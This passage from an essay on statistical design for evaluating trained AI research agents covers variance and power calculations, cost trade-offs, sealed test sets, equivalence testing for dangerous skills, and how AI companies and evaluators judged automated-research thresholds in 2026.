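The earlier values were 3 points for η (the spread between training runs), 15 for τ (between tasks) and 30 for σ (between repeats). Training runs then contribute 9/5 = 1.8 to the variance, tasks 225/20 = 11.3, and repeats 1,800/(15 × 20) = 6.0. The total is 19.1, so the standard error is 4.4 points. With only three repeats of A0, it would be 5.6 points.

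This assumes that the differences between tasks are the same for all five agents. If each training run happens to help on different tasks, extra runs will also reduce some of the variance between tasks.

The smallest gain the plan can detect with 80% power depends on the claim:

| Claim | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One named agent is better on these 20 tasks | 4.2 | 12 |
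| That agent is better on tasks of this kind | 5.4 | 15 |
| The method improves agents on these 20 tasks | 2.8 | 8 |
| The method improves agents on tasks of this kind | 4.4 | 12 |
| The method improves agents in new fields | 6.0 | 22 |

The plan is worse at detecting a gain in one agent than a gain from the method, because a single agent makes only three attempts per task. The last row assumes that tasks in the same field have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. It also uses a multiplier of 3.7 instead of 2.8, because five fields provide only five measurements. If the team took its 20 tasks from 20 different fields, it could detect a gain of about 13 points in new fields for the same number of attempts. (Having to estimate the spreads from the data would raise the other figures by up to a tenth.)

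### What the next dollar buys

Training costs vary widely. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents improve a 35-billion-parameter model by writing its training data. Each run had a limit of 16 hours and $500 for training. At $500 each, the team's five training runs would cost $2,500, slightly less than testing them. Faraday's training took about 53,000 practice attempts. At $5 per attempt, one such run would cost $265,000 and five would cost $1.3 million, so the $3,000 evaluation would add about 0.2%.

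With the cheaper training, the team could extend its plan in several ways:

| Addition to the plan | Cost | Fall in variance | Fall per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth training run, tested on all 20 tasks | $800 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One more task, if it already exists | $150 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| One more task that costs $500 to build | $650 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| A fourth repeat for each trained agent and five more for A0 | $1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

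The sixth training run is poor value at $800. The second costs the same but is excellent value, because it lowers the variance from 38.3 to 26.3 and the team cannot estimate η without it.

The third repeat was also a questionable use of money. Going from two repeats to three, and from 10 to 15 for A0, cost $1,000 and lowered the variance from 22.1 to 19.1. Adding ten more existing tasks with two repeats each would have cost the same and lowered it to 15.3, because adding tasks also reduces the noise from the choice of tasks.

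The best number of attempts per task depends on what a task costs to build. If building a task costs t and an attempt costs c:

1. Each task costs t + 2Mc, because the trained agents and A0 each make M attempts at it.
2. Each task has a variance of τ² + 2σ²/M, which the team divides by the number of tasks it can afford.
3. For a fixed budget, the variance is therefore proportional to (τ² + 2σ²/M) × (t + 2Mc).
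4. This product is smallest when M = (σ/τ) × √(t/c).

With these values, the ideal number of attempts per task is 15 if a task costs about $280 to build and 40 if it costs $2,000. If tasks are free, the team should use as many as it can and have each trained agent attempt each task once. Spreading the same 600 attempts over 60 tasks would lower the method's smallest detectable gain from 12 to 9.5 points.

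Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar formula for a single model's score in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found that even unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. That figure should not be applied to research agents. The 16 models got the same result on all five attempts at about 80% of problems, and much of the variance came from differences in difficulty, which mostly cancel when two agents attempt the same tasks. In the earlier example with a single checkpoint, unlimited repeats cut the standard error by two-thirds.

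Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three repeats in a pilot study, because a team that runs each task once can't distinguish variation between repeats of the same task from differences between tasks. On a large benchmark, repeating a random subset of tasks is enough. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, ran 880 programming tasks once and 220 of them a second time. Their intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random. These intervals cover only the planned runs on those 880 tasks, not new tasks.

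After a pilot on every task, a team can also give extra repeats to the noisiest ones, as *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes. The benefit may be modest. In ResearchGym, where the standard deviation ranged from 0.14 to 0.50 across five tasks, the ideal split would have lowered the variance from repeats by about 14%. A team that runs out of tasks may do better to vary the wording of its instructions. On a large multiple-choice test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that adding questions first and prompt variants second roughly halved the error.

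### The plan as a procedure

1. **Fix the claim and the smallest gain of interest.** The team might write: "Our method improves agents by at least 12 points on tasks of this kind." *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) points out that the number of tasks needed depends on how the decision is defined.
2. **Measure the noise.** A pilot on tasks outside the test set gives rough values for τ and σ, and earlier training runs give one for η. The team uses them to set the numbers of runs, tasks and repeats.
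3. **Choose checkpoints on separate tasks.** The same rule applies to every training run. If the team wants to make a claim about one of the five agents, it names that agent now.
4. **Seal the test set.** The team removes tasks that overlap with the training data and stores the rest where neither its staff nor its agents can read them.
5. **Set the looks in advance.** A dated plan fixes when the team will check the results, what would make it stop, and how it will analyse the scores.
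6. **Test the trained agents and A0 together.** Mixing their attempts in random order prevents a change in the model provider's software from affecting only one side.
7. **Report every training run and checkpoint.** This includes runs that collapsed and checkpoints the team rejected, with a score for every attempt.

Using the last checkpoint for step 3 can mean passing over a better earlier one. Of the searches in *RSIBench-Data* that continued after their best score, 78% ended with a lower score, though noise alone would usually cause this.

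#### A sealed test set in practice

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *RLiD*, a paper on training a language model to pick actions from a menu instead of writing them out. The main comparison used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. They wrote the protocol before starting any of its runs, chose learning rates on separate problems, trained eight models with each of four methods, and reported only final checkpoints. They also set aside 2,048 problems that appeared in neither the training data nor the ordinary test.

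The sealed problems mattered because the software had logged ordinary test scores during training, so according to the paper, it was possible to see those scores during development. The new method solved 44.4% of the ordinary test problems, and a standard method solved 32.0%. On the sealed problems, they solved 42.2% and 30.3%, so the gap was almost unchanged.

The paper gives the score for every seed, so readers can see how the extra runs changed the result. The new method led a hybrid method by 2.4 points on the ordinary test after four seeds, and by 0.2 points after eight. One run of another method crashed repeatedly, and the paper reports the seven that finished.

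Another experiment in *RLiD* shows the value of repeating a promising result. A less noisy way of assigning credit during training raised average performance by about 7% over 40 pairs of runs, a difference of 3.8 standard errors. The researchers then set a criterion for success before running eight new seeds in a slightly different setting. This time the advantage was 1.3%, which could easily have been chance.

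A sealed test set can still contain tasks that appear in the training data. For Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, the benchmark and training puzzles came from different random seeds, but 107 of the 128 benchmark puzzles had the same starting board as one in the training pool. The researchers made a new set of 1,024 puzzles without exact copies, and the models they first tested on it scored 5 to 8 points lower, perhaps partly because the new puzzles were of rarer types. Even so, 728 of the new puzzles were rotated or mirrored versions of training puzzles. According to the paper, neither set shows whether the models can solve new kinds of puzzle.

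#### Tasks that appear after the agent has finished

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen, which generates research tasks from a short configuration file. In one example, the agent writes part of a learning algorithm and tries it in two simulated environments. The software creates the code that tests the algorithm in two other environments only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't tune its work to the test.

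DiscoGen also creates new tasks with almost no effort, which favours running many tasks with few repeats of each. It can produce about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them belong to a single one of its 14 fields, so Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the field first and then a task within it. The sample size for a claim about new fields is at most 14, and nearly all of those fields are branches of machine learning.

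One experiment tuned an agent's instructions on 1, 5, 10 or 30 generated tasks and tested the agent in fields left out of the tuning. On the hidden datasets, the agent's rating rose steadily with more tasks, from 983 to 1,024, a difference equivalent to winning about 56% of direct comparisons. The increase is about two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The rating did not rise steadily on the datasets the agent could see, so a test on those alone would have missed the pattern.

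### When training again costs too much

The cost objection is stronger for larger agents. The 32 training runs in the main Countdown comparison took about 83 hours of processor time in total, because the model has only 1.5 billion parameters. A group working at that scale has little excuse for doing only one run. But few groups would spend an extra million dollars to retrain an agent like Faraday four times.

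Such a group can make a narrower claim and test it well. If it used all 600 attempts on one trained agent and A0, it could detect a gain of 7 points on these tasks, or 12 points on tasks of this kind in general. With 80 existing tasks, the 12 points would fall to 6. The attempts would cost $12,000, less than 5% of the $265,000 training run. Expensive training is therefore a reason to spend more on testing the one agent it produces.

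The paper's title and summary then have to keep to claims about that agent, not about the training method.

### Showing that a skill has not spread

A developer who advertises transfer has to show a gain greater than zero. Suppose the developer instead wants to reassure people that training an agent on machine-learning research has not made it better at planning experiments with dangerous viruses. The developer tests the agent and A0 on 20 such planning tasks, with 15 attempts each, and measures a gain of 2 points. The standard error is about 4.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from −6 to +10.

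The gain is not statistically significant, but that is weak reassurance. If a non-significant result were enough to pass, a developer could improve its chances by running a smaller or noisier test, which is less likely to find a significant gain. The developer should instead have to rule out a gain large enough to matter.

An equivalence test checks whether a change is small enough to treat as harmless. The developer first sets a margin, the largest change it would accept. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 2 points, which it describes as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The usual version of the test checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval.

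*Safety Under Scaffolding* found that one way of running the models had a statistically significant effect on safety scores, but that the effect was reliably smaller than 2 points. When the paper tested each benchmark separately, only 4 of 12 comparisons showed an effect reliably below 2 points.

If only an increase would be dangerous, the developer can check just the upper limit, which is the measured gain plus 1.645 standard errors. Here that limit is 8.8 points, so the test rules out a gain of 10 points but not one of 5. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one, so readers can apply their own standard.

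Ruling out small gains takes a lot of data. Even if the true gain is zero, the margin has to be about 2.5 standard errors for the developer to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain that large. With 20 tasks, that margin is about 10 points. A margin of 5 points would take 86 tasks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that it takes a median of 1,855 questions to show that a compressed model scores within 2 points of the original, and 7,420 to show that it scores within 1 point.

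#### When the agent never succeeds

An agent that fails every attempt at a dangerous task could still succeed on later ones. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper limit as 3/N after N attempts with no successes, which gives 5% for 60 attempts.

The rule assumes that the tries are independent. If the 60 tries are three repeats of 20 tasks, and the agent either can or can't do each task, the repeats add no information and the limit is about 15%. If one success is enough to do harm, even a 5% rate may be too high, since an agent with that rate has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The limit also applies only to the harness and budget used in the test, and a better harness might raise the rate.

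#### What AI companies do when they can't rule it out

Safety documents from 2026 rely heavily on judgment about AI research ability. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". Anthropic based the conclusion mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

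An evaluator can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread some instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. In November, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the stronger Mythos 5.2, calling full automation unlikely but saying it was uncertain about this.

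Anthropic argued that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, did not cross the threshold either, because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This comparison takes little testing, but the conclusion can be no more certain than the one about Mythos 5.

For hacking skills, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof and treated uncertainty as a reason to act when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" abilities under its safety framework.

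The dispute over Anthropic's pace of research shows how much the choice matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

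*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives a main estimate that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, so it supports a claim that progress has sped up. It includes 2, so a policy that requires proof of a doubling would not yet apply, but a policy that applies until the company rules out a doubling would.
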